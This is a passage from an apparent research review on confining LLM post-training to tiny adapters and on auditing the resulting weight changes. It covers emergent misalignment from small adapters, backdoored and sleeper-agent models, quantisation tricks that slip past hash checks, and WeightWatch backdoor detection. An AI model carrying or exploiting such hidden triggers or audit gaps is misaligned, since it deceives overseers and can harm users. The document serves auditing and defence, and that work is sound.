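Morris and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. They report that training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, the model reached 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

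The size of the gain depends on the evaluation. The untrained model scores 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in its main results table. In that table, the 13-parameter model scores 91.8%, so training adds 3.6 points instead of 15. The two sets of figures can't be mixed, because the 95% in the text is higher than the 91.7% the table reports for training all parameters.

The table also covers harder tests, mostly drawn from mathematics competitions:

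| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Average, including GSM8K | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

In the table, 13 parameters appear to provide about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 appear to provide 87%. But Morris and colleagues took the first and last columns from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study of reinforcement learning on models straight from pretraining. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B themselves and got 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on MATH-500, almost exactly the table's "untrained" scores.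 The table may therefore compare a pretrained model before training with an assistant model after training. If so, part of the apparent gain comes from post-training that Alibaba had already done.

Kulkarni and colleagues also ran TinyLoRA on ten models. On the Instruct versions, the gains from training a handful of parameters were too small to distinguish from noise, and even ordinary LoRA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B had more room to improve. Reinforcement learning raised its MATH-500 score by 6.9 points with 4 parameters, 16.9 points with 256, and 28.5 points with a LoRA adapter of 81 million parameters.

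Those scores come from answers sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. Much of the benefit disappears with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token. In one set of runs, training 16 parameters raised the sampled GSM8K score by 14.8 points, from 64.9%, but raised the greedy score by only 0.7 points, from 88.0%. On MATH-500, the sampled score rose by 14.8 points and the greedy score by 4.6. The pretrained model's greedy answers were usually right already, and training mostly made the model produce those answers more often when sampling.

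Other model families improved much less. With up to four parameters, the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. A likely reason is that they solved only 1–3% of their training problems at the start. In at least 90% of cases, all four sampled answers to a problem earned the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. Morris and colleagues likewise found that Llama models needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

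Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and a rank-64 adapter. They then trained a TinyLoRA version of the same base model to imitate it. The TinyLoRA versions kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they imitated across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

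### What very small updates seem to change

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal activity at some layer, whatever the input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training these vectors alone can match full reinforcement learning on standard maths benchmarks. It presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the pretrained model already has, which would help explain why training so few parameters can be enough.

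In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that the vector in the last layer acts mainly on the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector in the second-to-last layer raises the probability of words and symbols that describe a process or organise the text. Similarly, Chen and colleagues saw that Llama 2 with a retrained output layer began answers with "To" and set out the steps.

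Morris and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for TinyLoRA. The model may already be able to solve the problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Rank-1 adapters trained for reasoning, which a later section examines, also fit this explanation. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore looks broadly right for school and competition maths in models that already do well at it, but it has much less support for post-training that teaches a model something new.

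### Why reinforcement learning may need fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training to the information in each. A supervised example is a complete answer, and the model must learn to predict all of it. The example doesn't distinguish the features that make the answer correct from incidental phrasing, so the model must store both. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the rewards. If the model writes k answers to a problem and a checker marks each one right or wrong, the marks carry at most k bits. Over many samples, features that accompany correct answers are consistently reinforced, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

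Thinking Machines Lab makes the argument more exact for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Each update, G, is a direction computed from the sampled answer multiplied by a number called the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the answer scored. Given the answer and the training history, only the advantage depends on the reward function R. The update therefore can't carry more information about R than the advantage does:

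I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B,

where I is the information that G gives about R, H is the advantage's entropy (its average information content), and B is the number of values it can take. With two possible values, each answer supplies at most one bit, even if it is thousands of tokens long.

In one of the lab's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards could supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on the model had around 3 million parameters. Earlier research suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter had plenty of spare capacity. As expected from this estimate, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in the lab's reinforcement learning runs.

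TinyLoRA goes well beyond this prediction. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers each, could supply up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times the 208 bits the update can hold. Either most of that information was redundant or the task needed very little of it.

The argument shows why a small adapter can be enough for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that supervised training needs a large one. Morris and colleagues present that claim as a hypothesis, and experiments with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, count against a simple version of it. In Zhu, Alur and Kang's experiments, the TinyLoRA student wrote its own answers and the teacher's probabilities gave it a target at every token, which supplies far more than one bit per answer. In maths, the students still earned rewards about 10% higher than TinyLoRA models trained directly with reinforcement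 learning for the same number of steps.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result with larger adapters. Rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices, with 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the model, were trained on 100 problems to imitate the output of teacher models trained with reinforcement learning. The adapted models equalled their teachers on GSM8K and MATH-500 for all four pairs of models in the study.

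The source of the training text may matter more than the amount of information in it. The supervised TinyLoRA runs used answers that the model had not written itself, and Morris and colleagues say the results might change if the model learned from its own outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues' weight comparisons also suggest that the source matters, since supervised training changed few weights when a model learned from its own correct answers.

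Distillation is another way to confine post-training. A developer can train a teacher model without tight limits on its weight changes, then distill it into a small adapter on the original base model. The released model differs from the base model only by that adapter, even if training the adapter directly could not have found the same update.

### What 208 bits can and cannot limit

An update of 208 bits, or 26 bytes, can take 2²⁰⁸ different values (about 4 × 10⁶²). That allows a vast number of possible models, but 26 bytes is too little for training to have stored a memorised paragraph or a list of customers in any one of them. An auditor can be sure of this without understanding the update.

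The bit count has to include every choice the developer made after seeing results. TinyLoRA's random tables add no bits if the developer fixed them in advance, but trying a billion sets of tables and keeping the best adds about 30 bits.

Training data can also limit how much information an update contains. Anyone with the base model, the data and the exact training procedure could rebuild the update, so its information content can't be much greater than that of the data and procedure together. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that their largest fine-tuning dataset takes up only 30 million bits. By comparison, researchers have compressed weight differences to about one bit per parameter, which for SmolLM3 would still come to 3 billion bits.

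Zhu, Alur and Kang use the length of an update to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Suppose an update has length C bits and the developer trained it on m randomly drawn problems. With probability at least 1 − p, its accuracy on new problems falls short of its accuracy on the training problems by no more than

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/p)) / 2m],

apart from a small correction for sampling a limited number of answers. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. With the roughly 456,000 maths problems that Zhu, Alur and Kang used, it gives 1.3 points. For a rank-1 adapter with a million 16-bit numbers, even the larger set gives a limit above 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Their own compressed updates had guaranteed accuracies 6–11% below the measured ones, and still above those of the untrained model.

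The guarantee applies only to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. An auditor usually worries about other inputs, such as a rare trigger for behaviour that otherwise never appears (a backdoor). A model could keep its guaranteed accuracy in maths and still behave very badly when the trigger is present.

The size of an update also doesn't limit how much of the base model's knowledge it can draw on. The instruction "Act as a secret saboteur" takes 24 bytes, two fewer than the TinyLoRA update. A model that follows it can use everything it learned about sabotage in pretraining, though none of that knowledge is in the 24 bytes. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can't express every instruction a person might type, since they only adjust fixed mixtures of directions. But tiny adapters can produce harmful behaviour, as the next section describes, and counting bits would not have ruled it out.

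The update's bit count is little help to an auditor who fears that post-training has made the model play a malign character the base model could already play. That auditor has to study the base model and what the update selects from it.

### Where confinement costs performance

Updating few parameters limits learning most clearly in supervised training on large amounts of data. Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind earliest. They kept improving, but by less with each step.

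Teaching a model new knowledge takes more trainable parameters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on about 100,000 pairs of prompts and responses and on continued pretraining with about 20 billion tokens of text. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both settings, while rank 256 matched it on the prompts and responses but not in continued pretraining.

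A rough capacity estimate suggests why. The rank-16 attention adapters described earlier have about 17 million parameters and could store perhaps 34 million bits. Memorising 20 billion tokens at around one bit per token would require about 600 times that. This exaggerates the shortfall, because a model can learn from text without memorising it, but the gap is so large that the adapters would almost certainly run out of capacity.

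Confining training to the wrong layers hurts performance even when there is little data. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. A rank-256 attention adapter did worse than a rank-128 MLP adapter of nearly the same size. This is not a universal rule, since attention-only adapters succeeded in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, but those adapters imitated a model that had already learned the task. The lab also found that LoRA's performance sometimes drops more than full fine-tuning's when each training step averages over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank does not help.

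For smaller supervised jobs, LoRA does almost as well as full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two on four customer datasets at Baseten, a company that sells fine-tuning and model hosting. Each run used 5,000 examples, and the LoRA runs used rank-64 adapters on every linear layer. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower prediction error in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Lower ranks did slightly worse, and raising the rank from 64 to 128 made almost no difference.

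These results depend on suitable LoRA settings. LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning in the lab's experiments, and about 33 times in those of O'Neill and colleagues. The training target can matter as much. When Alderete and colleagues trained their small LoRA model to give a one-sentence reason after each safety verdict, its accuracy rose by 4 points and matched that of full fine-tuning. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help.

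Small models generally lose more performance when post-training is confined to few parameters. O'Neill and colleagues found that the average gap in prediction error shrank from 0.008 nats (the standard unit for this kind of error) at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. The effect was stronger at TinyLoRA's scale. In Kulkarni and colleagues' runs on the MATH training set, training four parameters raised the sampled MATH-500 score by 7.5 points in the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but by only 0.7 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Morris and colleagues saw the same trend and speculate that trillion-parameter models might need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, though their own experiments stopped at about 8 billion. The Baseten team found that ordinary LoRA came within 0.016 nats of full fine-tuning on a 235-billion-parameter model.

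A method could recover 98% of an improvement in prediction error and still lose a rare but important skill altogether, because prediction error is an average. None of these experiments takes a model from pretraining to a finished commercial assistant under a single tight limit on trained parameters. To do that, a developer would have to teach the model to use tools, refuse some requests, keep a consistent character and work through long tasks, often in several stages of training.

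Reinforcement learning also left far less for an auditor to interpret than supervised training did. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1-8B, which was enough for reinforcement learning in maths, has 224 pairs of detector and response. The rank-64 adapters that worked well in supervised training have about 16,000 pairs on a Qwen model of similar size, with roughly a quarter of a billion trained parameters.

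## What an auditor can infer from weights that did not change

The second premise of the argument for confinement is that an auditor does not need to examine the frozen weights again. An auditor can easily prove one part of this, that the weights stayed frozen.

Auditors usually check that weights have not changed by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same hash. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a base model and later ships an unmerged adapter alongside it. The auditor hashes the base file again, and a match means that the file has not changed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for such checks. The developer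 signs a list of every file in the model with its hash, so changing a file or the list invalidates the signature.

Merging the adapter changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the base model's. The auditor can still hash each matrix separately, and every matrix without an adapter should match the base. For the others, the auditor has to check the rank of ΔW instead.

An outside auditor may not have the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge proof for this case, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer publishes commitments to the frozen weights, and the proof shows that training updated only the adapter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records a training run so that others can check it later. With LoRA, the records take less computation to produce, mainly because the system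 doesn't have to hash the large frozen matrices at every checkpoint. Here confinement has a clear advantage over unrestricted post-training.

A hash detects changes only in the data it covers. Many released models are quantised, which means they store each weight as a small whole number, or code, and multiply it by a scale shared by a group of weights. A code of 3 with a scale of 0.01 stands for a weight of 0.03. Changing the scale to 0.02 doubles the weight without changing the code. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a hash of the codes alone would miss this, so the auditor has to check the scales too. Attackers can also adjust a full-precision model so that it behaves differently after quantisation, so an auditor should test the version that people will use.

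### Comparing the model with and without its adapter

If the adapter is still separate, the auditor can switch it off and on with one-line commands given in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The auditor can run the same prompt both ways, and any systematic difference in the output comes from the adapter. This is convenient, but an auditor with the weights from before and after unrestricted post-training could make the same comparison by running the two models side by side.

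A comparison like this can also miss a great deal. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without each of six public adapters on ten short prompts. One adapter was too weak to change the model's behaviour. Another had been trained on Llama 3, an earlier model with the same architecture. With that adapter switched on, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 80% of the prompts, as it did with one of the properly matched adapters, so the comparison didn't reveal the mismatch. But adding the mismatched adapter to a merge of four others cut the merged model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 61.5% to 38.1%.

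Some of that damage may have come from the size of the adapter's update, which had a norm of 46, while none of the others exceeded 17. Still, an adapter is a change to one particular set of frozen weights, and it may have a different effect when added to another set.

The mistake is also easy to make. In a random sample of 80 public adapters found by searching for two popular models, only six declared the right base model and made a non-trivial change to it. Most of the rejected adapters that loaded were for a different version of the model and may work well with that version. Aharon and colleagues add that an adapter can pass their checks and still contain a backdoor.

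### Why frozen weights can compute something new

Even on the right base model, frozen weights can start doing things they did not do before. Consider a single unit in a frozen layer that outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged:

output = max(0, z).

On some text, the unit receives an input of z = −0.5 and stays inactive. A developer then trains an adapter in an earlier layer, which adds 0.8 to the unit's input on the same text. The input is now 0.3, so the unit activates. Neither its own weights nor the weights that carry its output to later layers have changed, but those layers now receive a signal that they did not receive in the base model on this text.

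The same push of 0.8 has different effects depending on where the unit started:

| Input without the adapter | Output without the adapter | Input with the adapter | Output with the adapter |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An auditor who knew everything about the adapter but nothing about the frozen unit could not tell whether the output rises by 0, 0.3 or 0.8.

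The formula W'x = Wx + ΔWx still holds for each matrix, but it takes the input x as given. If an earlier adapter has changed the input to x + d, a matrix with no update of its own now produces

W(x + d) = Wx + Wd.

The term Wd depends on frozen weights and does not appear in the weight difference. In a network with dozens of layers, such terms pass through many units like the one above.

The unit still computes max(0, z), so an auditor who has already worked out how it responds to each input does not need to repeat that work. But findings about when the unit fires, such as "this unit does not fire on medical questions", may no longer hold. Much of what researchers know about the inside of language models is of this kind, because they usually learn what a unit does by observing which texts activate it.

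The position of the trained part matters too. Given the same text, a layer that comes before every adapter receives the same input as in the base model, so its activity is identical. If a developer trains only the last few layers, nearly all the findings about the rest of the network still apply. The trained model will write different answers, but its early layers will process that text just as the base model's would. TinyLoRA has no layers that come before every adapter, because its 13 numbers adjust matrices in every layer.

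### Emergent misalignment from small adapters

The hardest real case for this premise is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it harmful much more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues came across it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code. Some of the models claimed, in conversations unrelated to programming, that AI is superior to humans or that women are biologically inferior to men.

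Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on bad medical advice. They asked the model open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With 336 rank-32 adapters, one for every matrix in every layer, 18.8% of answers were misaligned. With nine rank-1 adapters, each in a different layer, 11.25% were still misaligned. The nine adapters contain around 170,000 numbers, about 0.001% of the model.

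Soligo, Turner and colleagues then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to misalignment. At each layer they averaged the activity over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference:

v = (average over misaligned answers) − (average over aligned answers).

Adding the direction v to the activity of the original chat model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 50% of its answers misaligned. Evidently, the frozen weights could already produce harmful answers if the model's activity was shifted along v. Removing v from the nine-adapter medical model cut its misalignment from 11.25% to between 0% and 1%, depending on the method. Removing the medical model's v from a 336-adapter model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports also reduced misalignment, from 20.2% to 4.5%.

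An auditor looking for this direction in a rank-1 adapter would probably start with the response vector b. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the cosine similarity between its b and the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so the match was better than chance but far too weak for most auditors to notice.

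The two vectors' effects on later activity were more alike than the vectors themselves. When the researchers added each vector separately to the original model, the resulting changes in later activity had a similarity of 0.42. Removing the misalignment direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, compared with 76% when they removed it from the model's activity at the adapter's own layer and 98% when they removed it at every layer. Part of the gap arises because the base model also contributes some activity along this direction, which the last two methods remove too. Still, the results are consistent with the adapter supplying a push that is hard to interpret on its own, and the frozen layers turning much of it into misalignment.

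The adapters were partly interpretable. The team trained simple classifiers on the detector readings, aᵀx, of the nine adapters. Two adapters seemed to contribute specifically to bad medical advice and six to general misalignment, leaving one unassigned. Steering the model with each group separately supported this division. But the team had to run the whole model on many answers, already sorted by topic and alignment, to find it.

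### Training a single layer

Emergent misalignment can also come from adapters in a single layer. Another replication trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, on insecure code with an adapter in layer 21, 31, 41 or 51. The effect was large for layers 21 and 41, moderate for 31 and essentially absent for 51. When a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband, one model with its adapter in layer 21 suggested putting a gun on the table.

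All 43 layers after the twenty-first in that model were frozen, so they were producing answers like this one with unchanged weights. Not every odd answer was a sign of bad intent, because all the adapters also made the model less coherent, and the layer-21 model sometimes wrote unrequested code.

The replication also averaged each adapter's effect into a single vector and found the closest tokens in the model's vocabulary. These were "Think" and "sheer" for layer 21, and an equals sign and a closing bracket for layer 41. None of these tokens suggests misalignment. But adding the vectors to the original model, scaled up 20 to 150 times, made it misaligned, though less coherently than the adapters had.

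Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced emergent misalignment to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They used rank-32 adapters to train three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and chose the five heads in each that contributed most to its misalignment direction. As each model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of those heads with those of the same heads in the base model. In the financial model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads in the same layers left the rate at 55.3% on average. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

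Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, which suggests that the base model's structure helps determine where misalignment occurs. But a head's output can change because of its own adapter or adapters earlier in the network. Haseeb and Tahir note that their method can't isolate which weight updates were responsible, so an auditor who had found the five heads still would not know which part of the adapter caused the misalignment.

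### How robust the effect is

Several papers from 2026 question how general emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, including with a single rank-1 adapter. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on bad advice had little effect. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

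They also tested a warning sign from earlier work, a sudden turn in the adapter's weights as the model becomes misaligned. They saw such a turn at around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the model's behaviour, and later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse. An auditor watching only the adapter's weights would have learned little about when the model became misaligned.

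Models trained on different kinds of harmful data do not always share a misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions from several such models. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. So an auditor can't rely on a direction from one misaligned model to detect or repair another. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight updates are very similar across harmful tasks. That similarity may also depend on how alike the training data are.

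Li and colleagues also found that the base model's activity helps predict which prompts the fine-tuned model will answer harmfully. They recorded this activity on the harmful training data and on 822 ordinary prompts. The closer a prompt was to the centre of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each combination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

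These papers make emergent misalignment look less mysterious and more dependent on the data, but they don't support the premise. Rao's and Li's teams both produced the effect. The base model also influences which prompts elicit misaligned responses, which is further evidence that an auditor can't understand the update without the rest of the network.

### Whether tools built for the base model still work

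An auditor could reuse tools that researchers built for the base model instead of studying the frozen layers from scratch. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If the labels stayed accurate after post-training, the auditor could reuse much of the work done on the base model.

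Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, tested whether a base model's SAEs can describe what an adapter adds. The study trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. It then ran the model with and without each adapter and subtracted one set of activity from the other:

h_Δ = h_adapted − h_base.

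Next, it passed h_Δ through SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the base model, and measured the relative error of the reconstruction ĥ_Δ:

error = ‖h_Δ − ĥ_Δ‖ / ‖h_Δ‖.

The Gemma Scope SAEs had errors between 1.13 and 2.46 across all 24 combinations of rank and layer, worse than the error of 1 that an SAE would get by always returning zero. New SAEs trained on the adapters' contributions had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on fresh text, an improvement of 46–86%. Prasanth K concludes that safety audits using tools built for the base model may miss much of what an adapter does.

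The test disadvantaged the base-trained SAEs, however. They were trained to reconstruct the model's full activity, but the experiment gave them the difference between two activities, a kind of input that was not in their training data. An SAE of this kind also adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. The constant suits full activity but could easily outweigh a small difference. Consistent with this, the errors were largest in layer 5, where the adapters' contributions were smallest. A fairer test would reconstruct the activity with and without the adapter separately, then compare the two results.

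The new SAEs' features also bore almost no resemblance to the old ones. On average, a new feature's best match among the 16,384 old ones had a cosine similarity of 0.071, while the best of 16,384 random matches would average about 0.067. The paper instead compares 0.071 with an expected value of about zero, which is the figure for a single random pair. The low similarity might mean that the adapter works in new directions, or that many of the new features had barely moved from their random starting points. It is hard to tell without a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the same base model.

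The experiment used only one dataset and one random seed, and the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts. These results therefore can't settle whether the activity the SAEs missed affects behaviour.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. Using an SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, the researchers compared the original model with a version trained on bad financial advice. They picked out 20 features that could be used to cause misalignment in the original and to reduce it in the trained version. They then fine-tuned the original again with a penalty for strengthening those features in the harmful direction. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The strongest penalty cut this to 2.8%, though 12% of answers became incoherent. At a milder setting, penalizing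 the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data, and incoherence rose by less than three percentage points.

So a base model's SAE can contain the features that matter for a known problem, even if it describes the adapter's whole contribution badly. But the list of 20 features was incomplete. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, even when they froze every layer after the one they monitored (layers 21 to 32). The SAE still reconstructed the model's activity well, and a new search found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment. In a case like this, an auditor could probably keep the SAE but would have to repeat the search for dangerous features after each round of post-training.

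### Problems that were already in the base model

All of these checks compare a trained model with its base, so they can't reveal a fault that the two share. Suppose somebody planted a backdoor in the base model. If the affected weights stay frozen, they cancel out in W' − W, and their hashes match. Switching off the adapter leaves the backdoor in place. The checks would also miss a backdoor that unrestricted post-training left intact, but confinement guarantees that the frozen weights holding it don't change.

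Auditing the change therefore requires auditing the base model too, and emergent misalignment shows that this audit must cover more than the base model's normal behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues got harmful answers from the original Qwen chat model by adding one vector, although the model had given few signs of such answers on its own. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a later paper by the same team, reports that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one domain, but that general misalignment fits the training data more efficiently and withstands disturbance better. It also reports that the general direction has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made that direction important.

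Auditors could still study the base model once and use the results for every adapter, but the study would have to cover behaviour that the frozen weights can produce after a modest intervention as well as behaviour they produce without one. Nobody has a method for listing all of this behaviour. Auditors would also need to test each new adapter running in the full model, because the frozen weights alone don't show which of those behaviours it will bring out.

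## Reading behaviour from weight differences

Testing every adapter in the full model would be much quicker if the adapter's weights gave the auditor some idea of what to look for. The third premise of the argument for confinement is that an auditor can read the part of the model that changed. Most of the evidence for this comes from updates that nobody designed to be readable. Some of these updates come from unrestricted fine-tuning, so they also help show whether an update has to be confined before an auditor can read it.

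### Using weight differences as an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed WeightWatch, a method that finds the main directions of ΔW and then monitors them while the model runs. In each layer it uses two matrices, the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the MLP. These are the matrices that write to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. WeightWatch has four steps:

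1. Take ΔW for each of these matrices.
2. Compute the SVD and keep the 20 strongest output directions, u₁ to u₂₀, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. At each token, compute the cosine similarity between the layer's activity and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag any new text in which a similarity falls outside its recorded range.

The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions to monitor. An update can change a matrix's output only along the update's u's. If a backdoor's trigger makes the update add an unusually large amount along one of them, the similarity should leave its normal range. WeightWatch can therefore succeed even if nobody can interpret the direction or the update.

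In one model with a backdoor, the twelfth strongest direction in a matrix was enough by itself to separate prompts that contained the trigger from prompts that did not, whether or not the request was harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions of variation in the model's activity. This separated the two groups when 313 prompts contained the trigger but not when only ten did, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will usually have no such prompts.

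The false-alarm rate depends on how much ordinary text the method has processed. Among n ordinary texts, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest similarity to a given direction and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this bound is about 5%, or about 10% if the method keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens, as WeightWatch does. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because the same few odd conversations had the highest or lowest similarity to many directions.

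### Backdoor results by training method

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The models were trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. This is the closest their results come to comparing confined and unconfined updates.

| Training method | Type of trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives |
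|---|---|---:|---:|
| LoRA | Single trigger | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Two triggers needed together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Multiple triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Sleeper agent | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Virtual prompt injection | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | Single trigger | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two triggers needed together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Multiple triggers | 93.33% | 0.60% |
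| Reinforcement learning | Single trigger | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Unrestricted training did not make the backdoors harder to detect. If anything, detection worked worst on LoRA, which is slightly surprising because LoRA tends to create strong new directions (the intruder dimensions described earlier) that an SVD should find easily.

However, the models differed in much more than the training method. The LoRA models came from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark, and the reinforcement learning models came from a competition. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves on data they generated. Each LoRA figure comes from one model, while each full fine-tuning figure is an average over 15 checkpoints from three training runs.

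The triggers differed too. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.67% result to triggers that included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained another LoRA model with rarer triggers, WeightWatch flagged 53% of prompts before the model began to answer, up from 27%. But the share it flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 66.67% to 69.70%, so common trigger words only partly explain the poor result.

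An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models shows how much the training data matter. These models were trained on BackdoorLLM's own dataset, which made their answers incoherent. WeightWatch flagged 99% of their triggered completions for single triggers, 56% for paired triggers and 73% for multiple triggers. With better data, the detection rate for paired triggers rose to 100%, a 44-point increase that is larger than any difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the table.

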